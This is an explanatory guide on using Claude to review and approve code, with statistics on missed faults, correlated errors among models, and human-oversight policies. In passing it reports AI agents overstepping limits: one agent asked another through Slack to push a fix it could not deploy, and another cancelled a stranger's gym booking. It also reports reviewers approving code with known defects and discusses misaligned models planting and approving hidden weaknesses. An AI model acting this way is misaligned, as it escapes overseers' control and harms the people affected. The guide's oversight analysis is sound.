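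The gap between people and AI is widest on problems that tests can't check for. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers changes to agent instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these files, often about something missing, outdated or unnecessary. Claude raised 3.2% of these concerns, Codex 1.3% and the open-source agent OpenCode 3.9%. This comparison also includes only concerns that people raised, so it leaves out any problems they missed. Still, a detection rate below 4% is a strong reason to have a person review changes to `CLAUDE.md`, although Anthropic's starter policy doesn't require it.

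### When the model has to give a verdict

All of those tests scored review comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Claude to accept or reject each change, which is much closer to approving it. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI review code before each push.

The sample was 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were labelled wrong and 35 correct, based on a stricter set of tests and a later check of those labels. The sample is realistic for an approver, because CI should already have stopped changes that fail ordinary tests. Three Claude models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, and could read the code and run their own tests.

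| Model | Wrong changes accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% at every effort |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6% to 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6% to 20% |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. More effort helped, but for Opus nearly all of the gain came between low and medium. At low effort, Opus reviewed 18 of the 90 changes without reasoning before it answered, and it accepted all 18, including six that were wrong. A team that uses Claude's verdict to approve changes should therefore avoid the lowest effort setting.

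The 45% may overstate how often Opus accepts wrong changes. A model that later reviewed the 55 wrong changes judged that for 32 of them, the original bug report might not have required the behavior that the strict test checked. Of the other 23, Opus at high effort accepted 8, or 35%. It accepted one of the six changes that clearly failed to do what the bug report asked. These groups are small, and no person has repeated the model's judgment.

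Django is also public, and Opus had evidently seen many of the official fixes in training, since it could reproduce much of their text from the bug reports alone. Remembering a fix didn't help it catch wrong changes. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong changes when it could recall the whole fix, compared with 31% when it could recall only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may compare a change with the fix it remembers instead of checking whether the change works. If so, it might do better on a company's private code, but the difference may just be because the bugs it remembers are harder.

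Shen and colleagues tested a single reviewer with one prompt, not Anthropic's Code Review. With Opus at high effort, each review cost an average of 12 cents. Code Review uses several agents and costs over a hundred times as much, so it should find more faults. Before using its results to approve code, a buyer should ask Anthropic how many known faults it misses and how many correct changes it flags.

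### Why a good fault-finder can be a poor approver

An AI reviewer that only comments on code helps whenever it finds a real fault, but one that approves code has to be judged by the faulty changes it lets through.

The table applies the rates for Opus at high effort to 1,000 hypothetical changes that have passed their tests, assuming that 50 of the changes are faulty.

| | Claude approves | Claude objects | Total |
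|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Sound changes | 896 | 54 | 950 |
| All changes | 919 | 81 | 1,000 |

Claude does well here as a commenter. It finds 27 faults that passed every test, and a colleague has to look at only 81 objections to get them. As an approver, however, it merges 23 faulty changes, and it would still merge about 17 at the more lenient rate of 35%.

Claude's record would still look excellent, because most changes are sound to begin with. Of the 919 changes it approved, 896 (97.5%) are fine, but a team that approved everything without looking would be right 95% of the time. The clean records that companies report after a few hundred AI approvals have the same weakness, since an approver that checked nothing could also have a good record on help pages.

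The table also shows why it matters whether Claude's review is added to a colleague's or replaces it. If a colleague working alone would catch half of the 50 faults, 25 get through. If Claude comments first and the colleague then checks the change just as carefully, only about 11 get through, provided the two tend to overlook different faults. If Claude replaces the colleague, 23 get through. Replacing the colleague saves the team a lot of time and leaves it about as safe as before, but it gives up most of the improvement Claude could have brought.

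Whether the colleague's review is worth the time depends on the code. At ten minutes per change, the colleague would spend about 167 hours on the 1,000 changes to stop roughly 12 more faults than Claude would alone, or nearly two working days per fault. Two days would be well worth spending to prevent a fault that charges customers twice, but almost nobody would spend that long to prevent a spelling mistake on a help page.

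A model can also find a fault and approve the change anyway. Across all the settings that Shen and colleagues tested, Claude accepted a wrong change 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews its written feedback named the defect. It may have treated the defect as unimportant or as outside the scope of the bug report. A person reading the feedback could have disagreed. A team that lets Claude approve changes should therefore check how its policy treats minor findings.

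Approval is also harder to support with evidence than rejection, because one failing example is enough to reject a change, but no number of passing examples proves that the change has no faults. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) measured this for tests that a model writes to check another agent's work. Rejecting a change was right 82% of the time when the change made such a test fail, while accepting a change was right only 30% of the time when the test passed. Both percentages depend on how many of the sampled changes were bad, but it makes sense that a pass was less reliable, because one new test covers very little of what a program does.

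### False alarms and how strict to be

AI reviewers sometimes err on the side of rejecting code. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests them on code that describes computer chips, they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs.

The wording of the request can change which error is more common. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on short Python exercises. When asked only for a verdict, the model accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones. When also asked to explain its verdict, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones. Current models are much better, so these rates are unlikely to hold today. Shen and colleagues told Claude to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, which may partly explain why it accepted so many.

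An approver should be strict, because its false alarms do little harm. When Claude declines to approve a sound change, a colleague reviews it, as would have happened without Claude. Reviewing the 54 such changes in the table would take about nine hours. If stricter instructions doubled the number of such changes and halved the 23 faulty approvals, most teams would gladly accept the extra review time. A simple way to be strict is to send a change to a colleague whenever Code Review has any open finding, however minor.

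False alarms do more harm when an agent acts on them. In *Fixed or Deleted* (2026), GitHub's Copilot reviewed five pull requests with no faults, three times each, and Claude models then worked through its comments. Haiku and Sonnet each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Five pull requests is a tiny sample, but a team that makes its reviewer stricter should keep PR Steward in Manual mode.

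## When the same model writes and approves the code

A second reviewer is most useful when they miss different faults from the first. If Claude both writes and approves a change, the team is relying on two copies of the same model to miss different faults.

### What a second person brings

When Tom reviews Maya's pull request at the online shop, he has different blind spots from hers. Maya may have forgotten that some customers pay in euros, but Tom set up the euro prices and remembers them. He also has different interests. Maya wants to finish before the weekend, while Tom is on call on Saturday and doesn't want to spend it repairing the checkout. If either wanted to slip something dishonest into the billing code, they would need the other's help.

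When Claude both writes and approves the code, one conflict of interest shrinks, because the copy of Claude reviewing a change has no deadline and didn't spend two days writing it. But the approver also no longer has to deal with the consequences, which was Tom's reason to be difficult.

The protection against dishonesty weakens more. An attacker who finds a sentence that misleads Claude can put it where both copies will read it, such as in a code comment, whereas fooling Maya and Tom would usually take two different tricks.

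### What PCI DSS, SLSA and SOC 2 require

Some companies have promised customers or regulators that a second person checks their code, and the wording of that promise matters.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to the shop if its systems handle card data. Under version 4.0.1, when a company reviews code manually, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding, and management must approve the code before release. It's hard to read "individuals" as including a model. This clause covers only manual reviews, so a company could call Claude's review automated, but the standard separately requires authorized parties to approve changes to live systems. The shop should get its assessor's view in writing before it relies on calling the review automated.

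SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering, is clearer. The highest level of its source track requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so Claude can't be one of the two. If Maya uses `/ship` and Tom approves the result, the change should still qualify even though Claude wrote every line, because two people have taken responsibility for it. The lower levels don't require a second person.

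Business customers often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the supplier's controls. The SOC 2 criteria require a company to authorize, test and approve changes, but let the company decide who does so. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own description of its controls. If the shop's description requires a second engineer to approve every change, any change that only Claude approved would violate it. The shop would need to rewrite the description before turning on Claude's approvals, and some customers may object to the new version.

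### What a fresh context fixes

Anthropic addresses the worry about blind spots by dividing the work among several review agents. Clinton says that each agent has a narrow focus and can look up past incidents. He argues that this works better than one general security agent, partly because the narrow agents "do not share biases and blindspots". If one makes a mistake or an attacker compromises it, another can catch the problem.

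The agents also work in separate contexts. A model's context is the text it can see while it works, including its own earlier reasoning. Suppose Claude misreads a comment while writing the free shipping rule and concludes that coupons don't affect the rule. If Claude then reviews the rule in the same session, that conclusion is still in the context and will probably shape the review. An agent that starts with a new context sees only the code, and may well ask about coupons.

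That helps, but a fresh context can't remove a weakness that Claude learned in training. If Claude is wrong about how a payment library rounds prices, every copy of Claude is wrong about it. A narrow task can help by focusing an agent's attention. An agent that looks only for security flaws may notice one that a general reviewer would miss, but the narrow task can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

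Cross-checking doesn't solve this either. The agents that vote on findings for Wang's team can throw out a false alarm, but they have nothing to vote on if no agent noticed the fault. Anthropic's rule that agents must write a proof of each finding has the same limitation.

So Clinton's claim is too strong for agents that run on the same model. They probably share fewer blind spots than one agent reviewing its own work in one session, but they still share some. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) argues more generally that redundancy requires diversity. People treat agreement between independent reviewers as evidence that a conclusion is sound, but copies of one model aren't independent in that sense.

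### How much shared misses cost

Shared misses are faults that two reviewers both overlook because they have the same weaknesses. The fraction of faults that gets past both reviewers is the fraction the first misses multiplied by the fraction of those that the second also misses.

Suppose 100 changes each contain a fault, and each of two reviewers misses 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer also misses 20% of the 20 faults the first one missed, so four get through. If the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first one missed, 16 get through.

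| | Unrelated misses | Mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the first reviewer misses | 20 | 20 |
| Of those, faults the second catches | 16 | 4 |
| Faults that pass both | 4 | 16 |
| Faults the second reviewer misses in all | 20 | 20 |

The last row shows why shared misses are easy to overlook. The second reviewer catches 80% of faults in both cases when tested alone, so a team can only tell the cases apart by testing that reviewer on faults the first one missed.

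A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose Tom would miss half of the 100 faults, far more than Claude would, but his misses are independent of Claude's. Ten faults would get past both Claude and Tom, compared with 16 past two copies of Claude.

Claude may miss more faults when it reviews code it wrote itself. Any fault left when Claude opens the pull request is one it didn't notice while writing and testing. If Claude tends to overlook similar faults when writing and reviewing, a miss rate measured on human-written code will underestimate how often it misses faults in its own.

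### Evidence that models miss the same things

Zhang and colleagues' test of four review tools also gives a rough estimate of how often the tools miss the same problems. Claude Code missed about 159 of the 234 problems, and the other three tools together found only about 22 of those, or 14%. Based on their individual scores, the other three would have found about 85 if the tools' misses had been unrelated.

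This probably overstates the overlap for ordinary bugs, because some of the problems depended on taste or local knowledge that no tool could work out from the code. It is still evidence against expecting a second AI tool to catch most of what Claude misses. The four tools came mostly from different companies, so two copies of Claude might overlap even more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance alone would produce about 33%. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This suggests that better models won't automatically be more independent, although choosing the same wrong answer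 isn't the same as overlooking the same bug.

People also tend to miss the same things. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of one program, then ran them all on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Maya and Tom won't reach the ideal figure of four faults in 100 either, so the fair comparison is between how much their misses overlap and how much the model's misses overlap when it both writes and approves the code.

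### Whether models favor their own work

A model might also judge its own code too leniently, which is a separate problem from failing to notice a fault. The evidence for this varies considerably with whether the work is presented to the model as its own.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own earlier answer or in a user's message. Across 14 models, the models corrected errors in their own answers nearly two thirds less often than errors in users' messages. They could evidently recognize the errors, but tended to carry on from what they had already written. This supports Anthropic's use of fresh contexts, because a reviewing agent receives the change as input instead of continuing its own answer. Unlike Claude today, the tested models weren't trained to reason at length before answering, so the effect is probably smaller now.

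A fresh context may not entirely remove a model's preference for its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to score news summaries without saying who wrote them. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than those by other models or people, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own work better, the preference grew stronger.

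These models are old, and summaries are much more a matter of style than code is. A reviewer that can run a program and see it charge the wrong price has less room for favoritism. Favoritism is more likely to matter for questions without a clear answer, such as whether a change is too complicated to maintain.

Neither experiment measured how Claude's Code Review performs on Claude's code. A team could test this by planting the same ten faults in changes written by Claude and in similar changes written by people, then counting how many Code Review finds in each. Ten faults would reveal only a large difference, but that is the kind that should change the team's policy.

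### Agents that leave the checking to others

Dividing work between agents may also create a problem that a single agent doesn't have. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents across 12 tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at meeting ethical and safety standards.

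*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, Claude had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Either a single agent built the whole program, or a project manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. All nine agents ran on the same model.

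With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview dropped the least, by three points, while the other models dropped by 12 to 17. A manager therefore can't assume that a stronger model will work more safely in a team, or that good behavior on one task will carry over to another.

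The transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why teams did worse. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, discover that it missed patients, or try to fix the problem if they discovered it. Averaged across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviors, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. It explained the results of the news task less well.

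Adding reviewers didn't consistently bring teams back to the level of a single agent. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and reviews by the project manager. In each setup, a coder couldn't finish until its part of the program passed review. The researchers then repeated all three setups with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but this didn't consistently bring teams back to that level either.

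In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote down the system's safety requirements before assigning any work and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 32 points over an ordinary team. Only making one coder responsible for safety added 26 points and only writing the requirements added 15, but either measure by itself was less consistent across models.

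Claude Ship also divides work between agents, and none of them checks whether the shop still works after today's 20 merged changes. A team that lets Claude approve changes should give somebody that job, preferably a person, and write down what must never happen, such as charging a customer twice.

The comparison is limited because the study's teams had to choose between two goals that conflicted by design, and most pull requests at a shop involve no such choice. A Claude model also labeled the agents' behavior from the transcripts, which is awkward in a study of whether Claude can be trusted to notice problems in its own team.

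### Whether Claude might pass harmful code on purpose

The assumption so far has been that Claude would report a fault if it noticed one. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and a badly misaligned one could write a hidden weakness into the login code and then approve it as the reviewer. This is much rarer than the writer and reviewer both missing an ordinary mistake, but a second copy of the same model offers little protection against it.

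Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether misalignment could lead to a catastrophe, and lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions. It assesses pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but rates catastrophic harm from it as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely" for the context-dependent kind.

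The same distinction applies to code review. If a model misbehaves only in unusual situations, the copy that writes the code might misbehave while the copy that reviews it, which has a different task, still flags the problem. A model that misbehaves everywhere will do so both when writing the code and when reviewing it.

In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would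 detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The Risk Report also contains Claude's review of the assessment, but that review has the weakness this section describes, so METR's opinion deserves more weight.

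A conclusion that depends on models' limited capabilities becomes less reassuring with each new model, and Anthropic has released several since July. The conclusion also concerns catastrophes, which an online shop is unlikely to cause. A planted instruction that misleads both copies of Claude is a more realistic danger for Maya's team, and the same precautions help against either danger.

Clinton gives a milder example from Anthropic. The company has an agent that investigates faults in its live services and may draft a fix but can't deploy one. After a model upgrade, this agent asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. The agent seems to have been trying to finish its job, and nothing suggests that the fix was harmful. But two agents aren't a check on each other if one can ask the other for help. Clinton concludes that companies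 should limit what agents can access and do, rather than rely on instructions.

### Another company's model, a test or a person

An AI reviewer from another company is the easiest remedy to add. It doesn't share all of Claude's training, and an attacker has to mislead two models instead of one. But if three other tools together found only 14% of what Claude Code missed, one more tool may not find much. The buyer also pays a second bill and gives a second company access to the code. Another company's tool may still run on Claude, as GitHub Copilot can, so a buyer should ask which model does the reviewing.

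The second tool should comment or run as a required check, but it should not be able to approve changes. If the shop required two approvals and let Copilot and Claude give them, they could both approve a change to a help page without Tom or anyone else looking at it.

Deterministic tests, which give the same result every time they run on the same code, are more worthwhile. They don't rely on a model to detect problems, and nobody can make them pass by writing persuasive text in a pull request. Anthropic tests for rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data, and Clinton says this testing triggers extra manual reviews. The shop could require that no order ever costs more than the total shown at checkout, and test this on thousands of made-up orders before each merge.

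A test is only as independent as the person or model that wrote it. A person should therefore decide what the most important tests check, even if Claude writes the test code. PR Steward shouldn't be able to change those tests without a person's approval. Tests also can't catch a problem that nobody thought of.

Human approval is the most expensive remedy and the only one that restores everything Tom provided. Tom knows things about the shop that aren't in the code, he has to deal with the consequences of a change, and his approval counts under PCI DSS and SLSA. He will miss many faults that Claude would catch, but that matters less when Claude has already reviewed the code. The shop should spend its first few hours writing tests for billing and login, and also keep requiring a colleague to approve changes to those folders.

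Tom's review is less useful if he reads Claude's first. He may check the lines Claude flagged and skim the rest, and will then tend to miss what Claude missed. On a billing change, he should read the code before he opens Claude's comments.

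## Deciding what people still check, and auditing the rest

Keeping a colleague as the reviewer for billing and login changes helps only if they read the changes properly. Anthropic has measured how carefully people review Claude's proposed actions before approving them, and the results are poor.

### The permission-prompt trial

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, such as one that deletes a folder. In auto mode, a classifier checks each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change.

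In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts.

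The testers also caught very little that the classifier missed. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, paid for the trial and published it to justify a new default. The gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason, but the post doesn't give the number of safe commands auto mode blocked in the trial, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had no project of their own at stake. Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, but by a smaller margin. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded those sessions, and the users weren't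 randomly assigned to a mode.

The trial is weak evidence about reviewing pull requests. A permission prompt shows a single command and interrupts someone who is waiting for Claude to continue, possibly hundreds of times a day. Tom may review five pull requests a day for Maya, and for each one he sees the whole change with its tests. His task is also harder, because a classifier can often recognize a destructive command from its text but can't determine from the code whether the shop promised free shipping before or after coupons.

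Willison recalls Cat Wu of the Claude Code team saying in July that the main risks in auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Here, "reviewer" means someone answering permission prompts.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that people are more careful with larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is more like a pull request than a single command is, although people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

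The decline over a session probably carries over to code review. If Tom has to approve every spelling correction, he may have less attention left for the billing change at the end of the day. That is a reason to ask him less often, starting with the changes where his answer matters least. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers use).

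### Where Anthropic keeps people

The Claude Code team uses a classifier to set the number of human approvers by risk, but always requires a person to approve changes to billing and CI files. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that a person must also approve changes to the auto-updater, which installs new versions on users' computers. This makes sense because a fault in the auto-updater could stop the fix from reaching those users.

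In an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Wu and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, describe how the team reached this point. A code owner still has to approve every change to the core of the product, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model). For many changes to the "outer layers", Claude is the only reviewer.

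The move to AI approval took more than six months. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing particular files once Code Review was catching every issue there, or at least every issue that somebody found. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases for the AI reviewer, and it reruns the whole set before adopting a new model. A set of real past failures is a much better basis for trust than a few weeks without problems, but a customer who turns on Claude Approvals starts without such a set.

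Clinton describes similar habits across the company. A new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, where it posts comments but people decide whether to approve the code. Meanwhile, the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Once a reviewer can approve code, Anthropic logs each approval with the reasons for it. People re-read a sample of the approvals, including a larger share of those where a fault would be worse. Outsiders can copy the method, but they can't tell how well it works because Clinton doesn't give the size of the sample or the number of bad approvals people have found in it.

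The incident in which one Claude agent asked another to push a fix shows why it matters where human checks are placed. The first agent had no permission to change code, but it could post in Slack, the company's chat tool, so it asked an agent that did have permission. The human reviewer stopped the fix without having to foresee that one agent might ask another through Slack.

Clinton's lesson is that an agent's access includes its access to other agents. The shop should apply this to PR Steward, which changes code in response to review comments. Any other agent that can comment on a pull request may be able to get code changed, even without permission to write code itself.

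### Sorting code by the harm a fault could do

Before choosing what Claude may approve, a team should write down the worst likely fault in each part of its code and how easily it could undo the damage. The shop's list might look like this:

| Part of the code | Worst likely fault | Undoing it | Who looks before the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages about using the site | A confusing instruction | A new edit, within minutes | The author, and Claude may approve |
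| Test data and internal reports | A colleague loses an hour | A revert the same day | The author, and Claude may approve if Code Review passes |
| Pages about prices, delivery or refunds | A promise the shop has to honor | The text is easy to correct, the promise isn't | A colleague |
| Ordinary shop code | Customers can't place orders | A revert, but the lost sales stay lost | A colleague |
| Billing, login, customer data, CI and agent instructions | Wrong charges, stolen accounts or lost data | Slow, and sometimes impossible | Two people besides the author |

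Reverting code doesn't always undo what the code did. If a change deletes customers' saved addresses, a revert stops further deletions but doesn't bring the addresses back. A change that is easy to switch off and has no lasting effects can go in a higher row, even if it's large.

The team can check its list against the past year's incidents. If three of them began in a folder listed as harmless, the folder is misclassified.

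Teams will disagree most about ordinary code. Mawer would have someone other than the author check all code, while the Claude Code team lets Claude handle much of the ordinary code alone. That team has a tested reviewer, can switch features off and releases changes in stages. Most small teams should start with Mawer's approach, because they have few of these protections and a missed fault would reach their customers sooner.

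### A trial beside normal review

A team can write a policy in observe mode, which reports what Claude would have approved, while people keep reviewing everything. The comparison is fair only if the policy also keeps automatic reviews running. Reviewers should also record their decisions before reading Claude's comments, because reading them first would make reviewers agree with Claude more often.

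Suppose the shop tries a rule that lets Claude approve any help page on which Code Review finds nothing. Over four weeks, 80 pull requests change only help pages:

| | Colleague wants no important correction | Colleague wants an important correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude would approve | 71 | 3 |
| Claude would not approve | 4 | 2 |

Claude and the colleagues agree on 73 of the 80 pages, or 91%. Despite this high agreement, Claude would have approved three of the five pages in which colleagues found an important fault, so the number to watch is in the top right cell. The four pages in the bottom left took the team only a little reviewing time.

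Someone should then read the three pages and look for a pattern. If all of them misstated delivery or refund terms, the shop can require a colleague to check such pages, as the list above does, and run the trial again. If the three have nothing in common, no simple rule will separate safe pages from unsafe ones, and the shop should keep having a colleague check help pages for now.

The table leaves out faults that both the colleague and Claude missed. To find some of those, the team can copy Anthropic's security team and plant faults. It could put 20 known mistakes into copies of old pull requests, in a test repository where nobody can merge them into the real shop, and count how many Claude would approve. This shows more about Claude's miss rate than a month of ordinary changes, most of which contain no fault.

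When the results are good enough, the team should let Claude approve only the lowest-risk changes. The observe and enforce settings apply to the whole policy, so the team switches the policy to enforce and leaves Claude on `comments` in every other rule. The team should keep this setup for a couple of months before considering the next row of the list.

### How many approvals to read again

Once Claude approves changes, people have to look for bad approvals after the merge. The team first needs to define a bad approval, and a workable definition is an approval that a careful colleague would have refused to give.

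If a share *p* of Claude's approvals are bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen approvals include no bad ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% are bad and the team samples 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that finds nothing wrong in 300 approvals can therefore be 95% confident that the bad rate is no higher than about 1%. If Claude approves 1,000 changes a week, a 1% rate is ten bad changes a week.

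The limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so it is easy to work out for other samples. The last column assumes ten minutes per change.

| Approvals re-read, none of them bad | Bad rate still possible | Bad changes a week at 1,000 approvals | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 30 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 500 hours |

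A single bad change in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 16 a week.

The calculation assumes the person re-reading would recognize every bad change. If that person notices only half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a rate of 2%, or 20 bad changes a week. So an hour spent reading six changes properly is more useful than an hour spent skimming 30. The sample also has to be random, because people who choose which approvals to re-read may pick short ones.

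Whether ten bad changes a week is acceptable depends on the kind of change. Ten confusing help pages a week would be a nuisance. But the shop couldn't check a large enough sample to justify letting Claude approve billing changes alone, because it would need to rule out a rate of even one bad change in several thousand.

In a risk-weighted sample like Anthropic's, people re-read a larger share of the changes where faults would do the most harm, so the team has to correct for the weighting when it estimates the overall rate of bad changes. Suppose Claude approves 900 help pages and 100 changes to internal reports. People re-read 30 of the help pages and find one bad, then re-read 50 of the report changes and find five bad. The raw rate, six in 80 or 7.5%, is too high because report changes are overrepresented in the sample. Applying each group's rate to the whole group gives an estimate of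 about 30 bad help pages and ten bad report changes, or 4% of the 1,000 approvals.

Another company's model can help a team choose which approvals people read. In five weeks of logs, paddo found 51 cases where another model had reviewed a change after Claude did. In 29 of them, it found a serious bug, including a refund that the program could count twice. This is a better result than the comparison of four review tools would suggest, but the count is rough. Twelve of the 29 came from one large pull request, some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. A team could have people read every approval that the other model objects to, plus a random sample of the rest, because some faults will get past both models.

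For a small team, sampling makes little sense at first. Claude would approve about 20 help pages a week at the shop, so even if someone re-read all of them, it would take 15 weeks to reach 300. The shop should read every page for the first few months, which takes a little over three hours a week. Claude's approval is still useful during that time because the reading happens after the merge, when no author is waiting for it.

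### When to take approval away

It's easier to agree on reasons for stopping before anything has gone wrong. Afterwards, someone will argue that the fault was a special case. The shop might return a rule from `approves` to `comments` if any of these happens:

- A change that only Claude approved costs a customer money or exposes anyone's data.
- People find two bad approvals under the same rule in one month.
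- The re-reading falls more than two weeks behind.
- Anthropic changes the model behind the reviews. The rule then goes through a short trial again.

Teams are most likely to break the third condition. Re-reading merged help pages is dull and nobody is waiting for it, so the shop will drop it in the first busy month. Clinton warns that the whole structure degrades if an agent's decisions "go unsampled". If the shop can't spare the time to check Claude's approvals, it doesn't know whether they are any good and should stop relying on them.

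The fourth is worthwhile even though new models are usually better, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at the few things a team depends on. Anthropic's incident between agents followed an upgrade. A team that has kept its planted faults and past incidents can repeat the trial in an afternoon.

The team should also check that it's gaining something. Wang measures the number of human approvals and comments per pull request, and how long each pull request waits for a person. If help pages merge no faster after two months, the shop has taken on a risk and an extra chore without any benefit.

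Any developer should be able to trigger a stop, and one named person should decide when to start again.

### Whether rules and samples count as oversight

It's debatable whether people still oversee the code if they write the rules and re-read a sample of changes, but most changes merge without anyone reading them first. Clinton thinks they do, and says human accountability is still central for code that Claude reviews and merges.

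Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) goes further, arguing that approving each action was never oversight. On this view, approvals are a queue that people learn to clear. Real oversight requires someone to set a boundary in advance, with time to think, and a system that enforces it and records what happens inside it. Unless sells AI agents, so the conclusion suits its business, but the paper has a good example. An Australian asked an agent to book a gym class. The gym's system let anyone cancel anyone else's place, so the agent removed the first person in the queue to move its user ahead. A permission prompt probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the user would have seen a booking, which is what they had asked for.

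*Unless* doesn't conclude that a machine should make the decision instead. It points out that even after Anthropic strengthened auto mode, auto mode still missed 7% of the attacks in one set of tests.

In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) no longer reads code unless it is "truly critical." For the rest, agents produce evidence that a change works, another model checks that evidence, and Bronsdon questions that second model about exceptions and judgment calls.

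Boundaries cover only what their author thought of. The shop's billing rule named folders, so it missed the function that rounds sales tax, which was in a folder not on the list. A colleague reading a change to that function would see that it affects every invoice. At Anthropic, the first agent's permissions also turned out to be a poor boundary, and a person compensated for it. Checking a sample of changes after the merge also catches some faults too late. If people re-read a billing change a week later, the shop may already have charged customers the wrong amount.

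The case against approvals is also much weaker for pull requests than for prompts. *Unless* objects that people judge a single step without its context, but a pull request includes a lot of context, and the reviewer can ask for more.

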